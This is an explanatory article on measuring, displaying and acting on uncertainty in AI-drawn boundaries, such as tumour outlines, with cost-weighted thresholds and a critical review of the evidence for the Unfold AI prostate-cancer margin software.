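# Communicating Spatial and Boundary Uncertainty in AI Outputs to Decision Makers

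## What it means to be unsure about a boundary

Boundary uncertainty is doubt about where an edge lies, such as the edge of a tumour on a scan, of the tissue a surgeon can safely cut, or of the stretch of coast a storm may strike. AI systems now draw many such edges. Confidence in an edge's position usually varies along its length, but the person who acts on it has to commit to one line. Researchers in medical imaging, weather forecasting and, more recently, language models have tried to estimate that variation, display it, and find out whether displaying it improves decisions.

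Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, describe a patient whose tumour boundary is hard to see on an MRI scan. The patient has a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, which involves the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs from front to back under the top of the skull. Before the scan, the patient received a contrast agent that makes the tumour bright. Ordinary brain tissue takes up little of the agent, so tumour usually stands out against brain. But the sinus also brightens, so it and the tumour look alike where they touch. A neuroradiologist rated the case at least 7 out of 10 for difficulty. The model still marked the tumour as one solid region with one edge.

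A surgeon has to cut somewhere along that edge. Outside the sinus, microsurgery can remove a tumour of this kind completely. Inside it, bleeding can hide the plane between tumour and vein, and *Analysis of the common complications and recurrence-related factors* describes growing support for leaving that part to stereotactic radiosurgery (tightly focused radiation). The radical alternative is to remove all of the tumour and rebuild the vein. *Challenging Resection of Bilateral Parasagittal and Falcine Meningioma*, a case report with a literature review, cites Sindou's results for this approach: the tumour came back in 4% of cases, 3% of patients died and 8% had neurological impairment. Any tumour left behind may keep growing along the sinus. An error of a few millimetres at the vein can therefore change the whole operation.

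Segmentation assigns each pixel or voxel (the smallest volume element of a three-dimensional image) to a structure, in this case tumour or not tumour. The contour is the line or surface that encloses the segmented region. It is derived from a probability map, an image that gives the estimated chance that each location belongs to the region. Guennoun and colleagues produce the segmentation by keeping every voxel with a probability above 0.5. A margin is extra tissue or area that a planner includes beyond the estimated boundary to allow for error. At the sinus, adding a margin means treating part of the vein.

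An uncertainty map differs from a probability map because it shows how unsure the model is at each location. A voxel deep inside the tumour might have a probability of 0.98 and one far outside it 0.02, but both have low uncertainty. Two voxels can also have the same probability of 0.5 for different reasons. One may have many similar training examples that split evenly between tumour and non-tumour, while the model may have hardly any evidence about the other. Some methods for computing uncertainty can distinguish these cases.

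The numbers on a map also need to be checked against actual outcomes. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of all the voxels it puts at 0.8 turn out to be tumour. Coverage is the share of cases in which a stated region or range contains the true answer. Neither calibration nor good coverage is guaranteed. *CONSIGN* (Viti, Karabelas and Holler, 2025) points out that most segmentation models produce heuristic scores, so a score of 0.8 need not mean a probability of 80%. *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment* (Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad, 2026) describes overconfidence in anatomically ambiguous regions as an obstacle to clinical use, and those are the regions where a surgeon would most want reliable probabilities.

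### Where the doubt comes from

*Uncertainty-aware Visualization in Medical Imaging* (Gillmann, Saur and colleagues, 2021) separates error from uncertainty. Error is the difference between a measured value and the true value, so computing it requires the true value. Uncertainty quantifies the doubt about a measurement when the true value is unknown, as it is for a surgeon before an operation. Doubt about an outline can have three distinct sources.

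The image itself may be ambiguous, in which case experts disagree too. *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation* had two radiologists outline the tumour on the same 30 CT scans. Their mean Dice score, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical regions), was 0.742, and the 95th-percentile distance between their outlines was 5.32 mm. For brain tumours, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that Dice scores between experts usually range from 0.74 to 0.85, and are considerably lower for ambiguous parts such as the core that does not take up contrast. The clarity of a boundary also depends a good deal on the tumour's location. *Domain-Specialized Interactive Segmentation Framework for Meningioma Radiotherapy Planning* (2025) contrasts meningiomas on the outer surface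 of the brain, which can have clear margins, with those at the skull base, which often wrap around vessels and nerves and are hard even for experts to outline.

Some of this disagreement is just drawing error. When one of the pancreas radiologists repeated the task after three weeks, the two attempts overlapped at 0.838 and differed by 4.51 mm, so a fair part of the gap between two radiologists is variation that one radiologist alone would also show. *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) examines a set of prostate scans, each outlined by six annotators whose outlines differed very little. It argues that where drawing error explains the differences, the average outline is a good estimate of the truth and the spread adds nothing useful.

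Agreement can mislead in the other direction, because experts can all trace the same visible edge and still not know where the disease ends. In glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, the bright rim on a contrast scan marks where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, but tumour cells extend beyond it. *Supramaximal resection in gliomas* reports that they often reach 10 to 20 mm into the surrounding tissue. Harper, Perryman and colleagues (2026) report in *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* that about 80–90% of recurrences appear within 2 cm of the surgical cavity.

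A model may also have seen too few similar cases. Hart, Yahya and Eldaly (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Handshake*, trained a standard segmentation network on a public benchmark of glioma scans and then ran it on 362 cases from a Texas hospital. For the whole tumour, the median 95th-percentile distance from the reference outline was 2.82 mm, but the mean was 5.82 mm and the worst case was 109 mm. For the tumour core, the mean Dice score was only 0.286. The Texas scans also include signal dropouts and poorly aligned image sequences, so unfamiliarity is probably not the only cause of the errors. Still, the gap between the median and the worst case shows that a model can do well on a typical patient and be badly wrong on another.

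Finally, the image may no longer match the body or place it shows. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery* (Geshvadi, 2025) explains that the brain deforms during surgery, so an outline that is correct on the scan can be wrong in the operating room. An evacuation map based on yesterday's forecast has the same problem.

### What more training data can and cannot reduce

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and ambiguity in the data, and most authors call it irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and Kendall and Gal's much-cited definition calls it "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) uses a very small counterexample to prove that this definition conflicts with how the field measures epistemic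 uncertainty.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin and hides the result. Every label at location 0 is a new coin flip, unrelated to the hidden one, while every label at location 1 is the hidden result. A model trained on a million labels from location 0 would still have even odds of guessing the label at location 1, but a single label from location 1 would reveal it. The model's doubt comes from a lack of knowledge, yet more data from location 0 can't reduce it. Young therefore distinguishes doubt that remains even when the hidden cause is fully known, doubt that more of the same data can reduce, and doubt that only data from somewhere else can reduce. Rare cases come close to the third kind. In a noisy version of the example, if one training sample in a thousand comes from location 1, a training set much smaller than a thousand samples gives the model almost no information about that location.

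More training data reduces a model's uncertainty about an outline when that uncertainty comes from unfamiliar cases, provided the new data includes cases of that kind. Another thousand scans from the original hospital may do little to improve outlines on scans from a second hospital's scanner. More data also does not remove ambiguity in the image. It can teach a model how often experts disagree about a blurred edge, and so improve its stated probabilities, but the disagreement remains until someone obtains a better scan or a tissue sample. Extra training scans also cannot show where a patient's brain has moved during surgery. That requires a new measurement, such as the intraoperative ultrasound that *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* recommends.

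The standard labels fit these cases loosely. Gillmann and colleagues class uncertainty about an image's position as aleatoric, although a new measurement can reduce it. The meningioma at the sinus is also hard to classify. Guennoun and colleagues map "epistemic-like" uncertainty, which they treat as reducible with more training data. They add "-like" because epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be hard to separate. The mapped uncertainty is high where tumour touches normal structures that also brighten, and they note that expert neuroradiologists struggle at the same places. If vein and tumour really do look the same on this type of scan, some of that uncertainty is ambiguity, and more scans of the same type will not reduce it. *Position* (2025), an essay on language-model agents, argues that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the definitions and the class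 of models that a researcher chooses.

### One location and the whole outline

A probability map gives the probability of tumour at each location separately. The surgeon is asking whether the entire tumour lies inside a given line, which depends on all the locations together.

If each of the ten stretches of an outline has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole outline is right depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the errors always occur together, say because a blurred scan spoils either every stretch or none, it is 95%. If no two stretches fail on the same scan, the ten 5% risks add up to 50%, so the whole outline is right only half the time. A planner who wants at least 95% for the whole outline, and doesn't know how the errors are related, needs 99.5% on each stretch.

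Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, treat the same problem for maps in general, with air pollution as one of their examples. If a map shades every location where pollution has at least a 95% chance of exceeding the legal limit, the chance that it exceeds the limit everywhere in the shaded area is generally lower than 95%. The area has to be smaller for there to be a 95% chance that all of it is over the limit, and larger for there to be a 95% chance that it contains every place over the limit. Similarly, a surgeon who wants to remove only what is surely tumour needs the smaller region, while one who wants to leave no tumour behind needs the larger one. *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation* (2024) builds inner and outer tumour boundaries of this sort and finds that guaranteeing both together makes them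 less precise, because the two must share a single allowance for error.

A probability map doesn't show how errors in different voxels are correlated. Suppose a patch at the wall of the sinus contains 1,000 voxels of one cubic millimetre, each with a 0.5 probability of being tumour. If the tumour has invaded either the whole patch or none of it, the patch holds either 1,000 cubic millimetres of tumour or none, with even odds. If the voxels are instead independent of each other, the total will nearly always fall between 450 and 550 cubic millimetres. The probability map is identical in both cases. Real anatomy is much closer to the first case, so Viti and colleagues object to methods that treat each pixel separately, because such methods allow masks that no coherent object could produce and give larger sets of possible answers than the image warrants.

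Even a statement about the whole region may not show the surgeon where the boundary lies. Guennoun and colleagues attach a 95% range to each tumour's volume, and for their best-calibrated model the range contained the true volume in 93% of the 68 test scans. Such a range is useful for judging whether a tumour has grown, but an outline can enclose the right volume even if it runs too far into the sinus and stops short at the opposite end.

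### What a single hard line leaves out

Once software cuts the probability map at 0.5, a voxel at 0.51 and a voxel at 0.99 look the same. The boundary is drawn with equal weight all the way round, so a viewer cannot see where it rests on strong evidence and where it rests on nearly none. This practice is still common. The 2025 survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* notes that traditional methods return one mask with no sign of equally reasonable alternatives, and UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* (2026) criticizes current models for treating every output as definitive.

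Other plausible boundaries can matter more than blur around a single one. In *Visualizing the Uncertainty of Graph-based 2D Segmentation with Min-path Stability*, Summa, Tierny and Pascucci (2017) show a brain scan on which a widely used algorithm draws a contour that misses an important part of a malignant tumour. Their method finds places where a quite different contour would satisfy the algorithm almost as well, and on this scan it recovers one that includes the missing part. They warn that a surgeon who sees only one contour may conclude that the tumour has a distinct edge, and cut with poor margins.

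Surgeons share this problem with several other groups. Radiation oncologists aim a beam at an outlined target while sparing the nerves beside it. Emergency managers use a line on a forecast map to decide which districts to evacuate. People who use general AI assistants often get only an answer or a plan, with no line and in the same tone throughout, so they have to guess which parts are weak.

For that last group, the boundary is the system's scope of competence: the set of inputs or tasks on which it performs reliably enough for a stated use. The same system can have a different scope for each use. When Guennoun and colleagues tested their best-calibrated model on 353 patients from Duke University, its outlines had a median Dice score of 0.93, the same as on the original data. But the coverage of its 95% volume ranges fell from 93% to 72.8%, perhaps partly because the Duke images had been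 preprocessed differently. They were therefore within the model's scope for outlining tumours but outside its scope for estimating the uncertainty in their volume. The earlier calculation for ten stretches also applies to tasks. An assistant that gets each step of a ten-step plan right 95% of the time, with independent errors, produces a fully correct plan about 60% of the time. This calculation does not show whether the assistant can report which step is doubtful.

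## Setting the margin from the cost of each kind of error

The same probability map can justify very different boundaries, depending on what someone plans to do there. In focal therapy for prostate cancer, for example, the doctor destroys only the part of the gland that holds the cancer, usually with heat, cold or electrical pulses, instead of removing or irradiating the whole gland. The gland lies close to the sphincter that holds back urine, the nerves that control erections, and the rectum. *Patient and Technology Selection for Focal Therapy in Prostate Cancer* (Dinckal, Rodrigues Pessoa et al., 2026) advises treating 5–10 mm of tissue beyond the visible tumour, because MRI tends to show tumours as smaller than they are. It also advises keeping heat and cold at least 5–10 mm away from the sphincter. A tumour 8 mm from the sphincter leaves no room for both, because even the lower figures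 add up to 10 mm.

The trade-off depends on the procedure. Irreversible electroporation kills cells with electrical pulses but preserves the structure of nerves and sphincters, so extending the treatment towards the sphincter does less harm than it would with heat. When a doctor is only taking biopsies, an extra sample from a doubtful area does little harm. A sensible line for biopsies would therefore enclose more tissue than one for freezing, even with the same patient and map. Before choosing a line, a planner has to know what will be done at the edge and how bad each kind of mistake there would be.

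### A threshold for one location

Suppose the map gives one location a probability *p* of containing cancer. Leaving that location untreated is a mistake only if cancer is there, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of leaving cancer behind. Treating it is a mistake only if the tissue is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over, where C_over is the cost of destroying healthy tissue. Treating is the cheaper choice when

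(1 − *p*) × C_over < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

If a miss does four times as much harm as overtreatment, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. At a location with a probability of 0.3, leaving the tissue has an expected harm of 1.2 and treating it has an expected harm of 0.7, so the planner should treat it. At 0.1, the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so the planner should leave it. The common threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors do equal harm.

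The relative harm of the two errors can vary around a tumour. If destroying healthy tissue beside the sphincter is four times as bad as missing cancer there, the threshold at that spot is 0.8. A planner could reasonably use 0.8 there and 0.2 on the other side of the tumour.

Nobody can weigh these harms exactly, and patients will disagree about them, so the planner can draw the line for several plausible ratios. If a miss is between three and nine times as harmful as overtreatment, the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.1. The lines at those two thresholds nearly coincide where the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.05 within 2 mm, and the exact ratio hardly matters there. If the probability instead falls slowly over 15 mm, the lines may be several millimetres apart, and the planner should ask the patient what matters most.

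The rule also depends on calibration. If only 10% of the locations that the model gives a probability of 0.3 contain cancer, a planner with a threshold of 0.2 will treat all of them, even though leaving them untreated would be better.

### Why this rule does not enclose the whole tumour

As with the ten stretches of an outline, the chance that all the cancer is inside the line depends on how the errors are related. A threshold of 0.2 therefore does not imply an 80% chance, or any other particular chance. If the rule leaves out 100 locations, each with a 0.1 probability of being cancerous, the chance of leaving some cancer behind is 10% if the locations can only be all cancerous or all healthy together, and close to 100% if they are independent.

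The rule adds up costs location by location, so ten missed locations count as ten times as bad as one. That may be fair for healthy tissue, where harm tends to grow with the amount destroyed. It fits less well for a tumour that can regrow from whatever remains, because missing even one fragment causes most of the harm.

In that situation the planner should compare whole regions. The expected harm of choosing a region is the chance that any cancer lies outside it, multiplied by the harm of leaving cancer behind, plus the harm to the healthy tissue inside it. This calculation needs the probability that a region contains all the cancer, which the map alone does not give.

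### One margin for everyone

Radiotherapy planners have long dealt with the whole target at once, without any probability map. In 2000 Marcel van Herk and colleagues published a recipe for the width of the margin around a target:

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ.

Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors, which stay the same throughout a patient's treatment. Examples are an outline that is too small and a planning scan taken when the organ was in an unusual position. σ is the standard deviation of the random errors, such as small daily differences in how the patient lies on the table. Systematic errors get the larger weight because they leave the same edge short of dose at every session, while random errors mostly blur the dose.

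The recipe is designed so that, in 90% of patients, every part of the target receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose. The figure of 2.5 follows from this goal because, if systematic errors are normally distributed with the same spread in all three directions, 90% of patients have a total displacement of less than 2.5 standard deviations.

Suppose the systematic errors have standard deviations of 2 mm for the outline, 2 mm for positioning and 1 mm for organ motion. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 3 mm. With a random error of 3 mm, the margin is 7.5 + 2.1, or 9.6 mm. Halving the systematic error would cut the margin by 3.75 mm, but halving the random error would cut it by only about 1 mm.

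The recipe assumes many treatment sessions, a dose that follows the shape of the target closely, and a target that shifts without rotating or changing shape. The last assumption fits outline errors poorly, because an outline can be right on one side of a tumour and 10 mm short on the other, and a shift of the whole target would not produce that error.

The formula has no term for the cost of each kind of error, but choosing the 90% goal involves a judgement about it. Enclosing the displacement in 99% of patients would require a multiplier of about 3.4 instead of 2.5, which adds 2.6 mm to the margin in this example. Whether the wider margin is worthwhile depends on what tissue lies in the added 2.6 mm.

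Focal therapy has its own standard margins. Some doctors treat the whole half of the prostate that contains the tumour, and others add 10 mm all round the visible lesion. Both are easy to apply, but prostate tumours often extend further in one direction than another, and a standard margin does not use the patient's biopsy results.

### How Unfold AI turns a map into a margin

Unfold AI is a program made by Avenda Health for planning prostate treatment. It draws a margin for each patient and estimates the chance that the margin encloses all the cancer that matters. The US FDA cleared it in November 2022 as an aid to doctors.

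*Prediction and Mapping of Intraprostatic Tumor Extent with Artificial Intelligence* (Priester, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The inputs are an MRI scan, outlines of the prostate and any suspicious regions, a prostate-specific antigen blood test, and the location and laboratory result of each biopsy sample. A neural network extracts features from the image around a given point. A second model, built from decision trees, combines these features with the blood result and the point's position relative to the biopsies, the suspicious regions and the edge of the gland. It outputs the probability of clinically significant cancer (grade group 2 or above on a scale of 1 to 5) at that point. Repeating this for every voxel in the prostate produces what the company calls a cancer estimation map.

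The developers trained the model on biopsy samples, each of which covers one small spot, so the training could not show how often a contour would enclose a whole tumour. They measured that separately in 50 men whose prostates had been removed. A pathologist had marked the cancer on slices of each gland, and the developers had aligned the slices with the MRI scan. For each threshold on the map, they drew the contour in all 50 men and counted how many contours enclosed all the significant cancer. If 40 did, that threshold got a score of 80%. The encapsulation confidence score is based on a lookup table of these percentages.

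Counting each of the 50 men as one success or one failure for the whole gland addresses the problem of the 100 excluded locations, because nobody has to model how errors in neighbouring voxels are correlated.

The score is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 men. Each man moves it by two percentage points, and an observed rate of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The score also depends only on the threshold, so two patients at the same threshold get the same score even if one has clear signs of further cancer on the opposite side. Their contours differ in how much of the prostate they cover. A man with a small tumour and low probabilities elsewhere may reach a high score with a small contour, while a man with a large tumour may need one that covers most of the gland.

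The software plots this trade-off as a curve of the score against the treated share of the prostate. The doctor can choose any point on the curve. The default is the point where the score minus the treated share, both in percent, is greatest. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, and the last column gives a miss four times as much weight.

| Share of prostate treated | Confidence score | Score minus volume | 4 × score minus volume |
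|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 210 |
| 40% | 78% | 38 | 272 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 | 310 |
| 60% | 95% | 35 | 320 |

The default here would treat 50% of the prostate. Subtracting the percentage of the prostate treated from the percentage chance of enclosing all the cancer involves a value judgment, because it makes a one-point rise in that chance worth exactly 1% of the prostate. Leaving cancer outside the line therefore counts as just as bad as treating the entire gland. A patient who thinks missing cancer is four times as bad as treating the entire gland should treat 60%.

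Priester and colleagues expected the default to be the best margin because it balances likely success against the size of the treatment. They weight the two equally, but do not derive that weighting from patients' preferences or measured harms. The default also gives every cubic centimetre the same weight, whether it lies beside the sphincter or in the middle of the gland.

### The test on 50 new patients

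Priester and colleagues tested the default margin on 50 consecutive patients from Stanford who met the same entry criteria. Before surgery, each had a visible lesion with cancer of grade group 2 or 3, and the significant cancer seemed to be confined to one half of the gland or to its front. None of the Stanford data was used to train the model or build the lookup table. All the men had their prostates removed, so the test compares lines on a scan with pathology slides, and none of these margins guided a treatment. A negative margin here means the line enclosed all the significant cancer.

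| | Visible lesion only | Lesion plus 10 mm | Half-gland | AI default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative margin | 0% | 74% | 56% | 80% |
| Negative margin, largest tumour only | 0% | 82% | 66% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (cancerous voxels inside the line) | 37% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Specificity (cancer-free voxels outside it) | 98% | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| Share of prostate inside the line | 5% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
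| Mean distance of cancer beyond the line | 12.0 mm | 3.2 mm | 3.8 mm | 1.6 mm |

The boundary of the visible lesion alone left some cancer outside in every patient. The AI default covered 97% of the cancerous voxels on average but still left some cancer outside in one patient in five, so high voxel coverage does not ensure that the whole tumour is covered.

The comparison with half-gland treatment is the most convincing. The AI margin enclosed all the cancer in 80% of patients, and the half-gland margin did so in only 56% (p = 0.01). Size does not explain the difference, because both margins covered about half of the prostate. The AI margin succeeded in all 28 patients in whom the half-gland margin did, and in 12 of the other 22. In ten of those 12, the largest tumour crossed the midline of the gland, and the AI margin extended across the midline to enclose it.

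The case for the AI margin over the 10 mm margin is much weaker. The difference of 80% against 74% was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), and neither was the difference for the largest tumour (p = 0.24). Priester and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for this comparison. Cancer extended a shorter distance beyond the AI margin, but that margin also included significantly more of the prostate and spared less healthy tissue. A wider margin of perhaps 12 or 13 mm around the lesion would also have enclosed more cancer. The study did not test one, so it is unclear whether the AI margin's small advantage came from its shape or simply from its size.

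The default's criterion is the negative margin rate minus the treated share. It gives about 34 for the 10 mm margin and 28 for the AI margin, so the 10 mm margin did better by that measure. The AI margin is better only if leaving cancer outside the margin is about twice as bad as treating the whole gland, and only if its six-point advantage in negative margin rate is real.

Seven of the AI margin's ten failures involved smaller tumours separate from the main one. Biopsy had usually found cancer there but put it in grade group 1, too low to count as significant, and pathology after surgery raised the grade. Priester and colleagues therefore list several grade 1 samples or a visible grade 1 lesion outside the margin as warning signs. A score based only on the threshold would not fall for a patient with either sign.

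Across all thresholds, the predicted and observed rates of negative margins had an R² of 0.98 and a median difference of four percentage points. The median difference is more informative, because a high R² is easy to get when both rates must rise as the contour grows and every point on the graph comes from the same 50 men. A median difference of four points is a good result for a table built from 50 cases and applied at a different hospital, on scanners from a different manufacturer.

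### What physicians did with it

A doctor may ignore a good margin or make it worse. Mota, Priester and Shubert (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves the Ability of Physicians to Identify Prostate Cancer Extent*, asked seven urologists and three radiologists to outline the cancer in the same 50 patients twice. They first drew by hand, using the MRI scan, an expert radiologist's outline of the suspicious region and a written biopsy report. At least four weeks later they used Unfold AI, which displayed its default contour and let them choose another threshold along the curve. Both times, they were told to prioritize enclosing all significant cancer over sparing other tissue.

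Physicians' contours enclosed all the cancer in 1.6% of readings (8 of 500) without the software and 72.8% with it. With the software, physicians also took 2.0 minutes per case instead of 3.5, and their contours varied less from one physician to another. However, the contours included more healthy tissue, lowering specificity from 96.2% to 72.1%.

The gain is not in doubt, but its exact size is less clear. The paper reports a mean gain of 71.2 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 75.1 to 92.4, which does not contain that mean. The main text does not explain the mismatch.

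However, the unaided figure is a poor guide to what happens in treatment, because doctors who plan focal therapy usually add a margin around the lesion they can see. The physicians' hand-drawn contours covered only 38% of the cancerous voxels, almost the same as the 37% for the bare visible lesion at Stanford, so most of them seem to have traced roughly what they could see. In the Stanford patients, adding a 10 mm ring around the visible lesion raised the rate of negative margins from zero to 74%, about as high as the physicians reached with AI. The two figures come from different patients and aren't directly comparable, but much of the improvement with AI may come from drawing a larger region of any reasonable shape. Mota and colleagues did not include a group that added a fixed margin.

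Half-gland treatment enclosed all the cancer in 86.0% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the physicians' AI-assisted contours, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.70). Its specificity was much lower, at 53.4%. If we take these averages at face value, the AI-assisted contours spared an extra 19% of the healthy tissue but left cancer outside in an extra 13% of cases. Half-gland treatment would then be the better choice for anyone who thinks leaving cancer behind is more than about 1.4 times as bad as destroying all the healthy tissue in the prostate.

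Half-gland treatment succeeded in 56% of the Stanford patients and 86% of Mota and colleagues' patients. Choosing men whose cancer seemed to be on one side may have favoured the treatment, as Mota and colleagues suggest, but it cannot explain the gap, because the Stanford researchers chose patients in nearly the same way. The gap shows that a ranking of margins from 50 patients at one hospital may not hold at another.

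UCLA Health's news release *AI is helping doctors see prostate cancer more clearly* describes the software's predictions of tumour size as 45 times more precise than doctors' own. That figure is 72.8% divided by 1.6%, the rates at which the software's and the doctors' contours enclosed all the cancer, and does not measure precision in estimating size. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 67.2% to 84.7%.

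### Changed treatment choices

Seven of the ten physicians also recorded their treatment recommendation after each session. The urologists changed their recommendation in 28% of cases, the figure given in the paper's summary. The radiologists changed theirs in 61%, and the rate for all seven was 42%.

The totals changed much less than that. Among urologists, recommendations for focal therapy rose from 12.5% to 21.5% of cases, and recommendations for removing the prostate fell from 58% to 52%. Among radiologists, recommendations for removal rose from 11.3% to 16.7%. Many individual changes must have cancelled each other out. Some would probably have happened without any AI, since physicians who see a difficult case again after a month do not always reach the same decision. The study did not measure how often that happens. It also did not judge whether the new recommendations were better, so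 the 28% shows that the software can influence decisions but not that it improves them.

### Who ran the studies, and on which patients

Avenda Health had a large role in both studies. Seven of the reader study's eight authors were its employees, co-founders or consultants. Four of the Stanford study's ten authors were employees or co-founders, and the company supplied the software and helped design, analyse and write up the study. Two Stanford authors without commercial ties had full access to the data. In both studies, scripts scored the contours against pathology, which leaves little room for favourable judgement at that stage. The company's influence is more likely to matter in the choice of comparisons, such as the reader study's omission of a fixed margin around the visible lesion.

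All ten physicians worked unaided first and with AI second, so practice could account for some of the gain. Mota and colleagues chose this order because they expected that using the software would change how physicians drew afterwards. A follow-up session supported this, as the same physicians did markedly better by hand after exposure to the AI. This result justifies the order, but it also suggests that part of the benefit is a general lesson, such as "draw larger", which a short training course might teach.

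The developers may have built the confidence score on the same 50 patients who were in the reader study. Priester and colleagues selected 50 of 124 prostatectomy cases for the lookup table. Mota and colleagues also selected 50 of 124, with nearly the same criteria, and both teams used 3D-printed moulds to align the tissue with the scans. However, the papers give different dates, 2013 to 2017 and 2011 to 2016, and neither main text states whether the patients are the same. Innolitics' *Avenda Health AI Prostate Cancer Planning Software*, a copy of the FDA's public summary, describes the 50 patients in the software's standalone test as independent, but not those in the reader study.

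If the two groups are the same patients, the score that guided the physicians was correct for them by construction. A threshold with a score of 80% would have enclosed all the cancer in exactly 80% of these patients, but the score would be less exact for new ones. The Stanford result is therefore better evidence for the score, and the reader study is mainly evidence that physicians will accept a larger contour when the software offers one.

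### From a line on a scan to a patient's outcome

Even when the line drawn on a scan encloses the tumour, a cure requires that the treatment kill the tissue right up to that line and that no new cancer appear. Aker, Brisbane and colleagues (2023), in *Cryotherapy for partial gland ablation of prostate cancer*, followed 143 men after doctors froze part of the prostate. At six months, 103 of the 136 men who had a biopsy were free of significant cancer. Of those 103, 71 had another biopsy at 18 months, and 46 of the 71 were still free of it.

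The closest thing to outcome data for Unfold AI comes from Brisbane, Priester and colleagues (2024), in *Focal therapy of prostate cancer*. They retrospectively applied the software to 204 men who had received partial freezing between 2017 and 2022. Its estimate of tumour volume predicted the result moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for tumour grade (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). Because the software had not influenced anyone's treatment, the study tests its use for selecting patients, not for drawing margins.

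Restricting the treatment to tumours of 1.5 cubic centimetres or less would have prevented 72% of the failures, but it would also have excluded 42% of the men whose treatment succeeded. UCLA Health's *Artificial intelligence tool helps predict who will benefit from focal therapy*, the news release for this study, gives the first number and omits the second. About 78% of the men were free of significant cancer at six months. If both percentages define success this way, the limit would have avoided about 33 failures and excluded about 67 men who did well, or about two for every failure avoided. The limit is worth adopting only if a failed treatment is more than twice as bad as denying focal therapy to someone it would have helped. Brisbane and colleagues chose the limit using the same 204 men, so it will probably perform somewhat worse on others.

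A surgeon removing the whole prostate faces a similar trade-off in deciding whether to spare the nerves beside it. Priester, Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Extracapsular extension risk assessment using an artificial intelligence prostate cancer mapping algorithm*, used the map to predict whether cancer had spread through the outer edge of the gland. It had done so in 56 of the 271 rear quarters of the prostate, which lie next to the nerves. The AI missed nine of these and a radiologist's MRI score missed 15, but the AI produced about 45 false alarms against 34 for MRI. A surgeon who acted on every AI alarm rather than every MRI alarm would avoid six misses but make 11 more unnecessary nerve removals, which is worthwhile only if a miss does nearly twice as much harm as an unnecessary removal. The study set its alarm threshold with a standard statistical rule that does not account for these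 harms.

Priester and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the software's true clinical effect was impossible to predict from retrospective data, and that a prospective study was being planned. In June 2026 Dinckal and colleagues reported that AI planning tools still had not been prospectively validated for stand-alone use in deciding who should have focal therapy or how much tissue to destroy. Randomised comparisons of focal therapy with surgery or radiotherapy are also very limited, so the harm from a missed tumour, which every threshold in this calculation depends on, is uncertain too.

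## Computing and checking a confidence value for each part of the output

Weighing a miss against overtreatment gives a sensible boundary only if the probability at each location is roughly right. A segmentation network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every voxel. The simplest uncertainty map uses this number directly, with uncertainty highest at 0.5 and lowest at 0 and 1. Researchers often express this uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds). A probability of 0.9 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a probability of 0.99 has about 0.08 bits.

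A single network can learn from its training labels that experts disagree about a certain kind of tissue, and output a value near 0.5 there. But it often outputs a confident value for tissue unlike any in its training data, and that value does not indicate that the tissue is unfamiliar. Most other methods therefore obtain several predictions for each voxel and measure how much they differ.

### Getting several predictions for each voxel

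*Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on whole-body CT scans from 45 patients. The task was to outline the lymph nodes and spleen for a treatment that irradiates marrow and lymph nodes throughout the body before a transplant.

For a deep ensemble, they trained five networks, each on a different four-fifths of the training patients, and averaged the five probabilities at each voxel. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere, chance differences in training lead to different answers, so disagreement mostly reflects gaps in what the networks have learned. But networks with similar training data can share a gap. In Young's example of the hidden coin toss, every network would output 0.5 and the ensemble would show no disagreement, although one label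 from the right place would reveal the answer.

A checkpoint ensemble takes less computation to train because it uses saved versions of one network. Brioso and colleagues repeatedly raised the learning rate during a single training run. Each increase pushed the network away from the solution it had settled on, and they saved versions as it settled again.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. If it stays on at prediction time, each pass through the network uses a different set of units and gives a slightly different answer. The spread of these answers is meant to capture the same gaps in learning as the spread across an ensemble, but the passes share one set of weights and their answers often differ too little. When Guennoun and colleagues used dropout to compute 95% ranges for meningioma volume,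 the ranges contained the true volume in only 66–72% of the team's own test scans and 18–21% of the scans from Duke.

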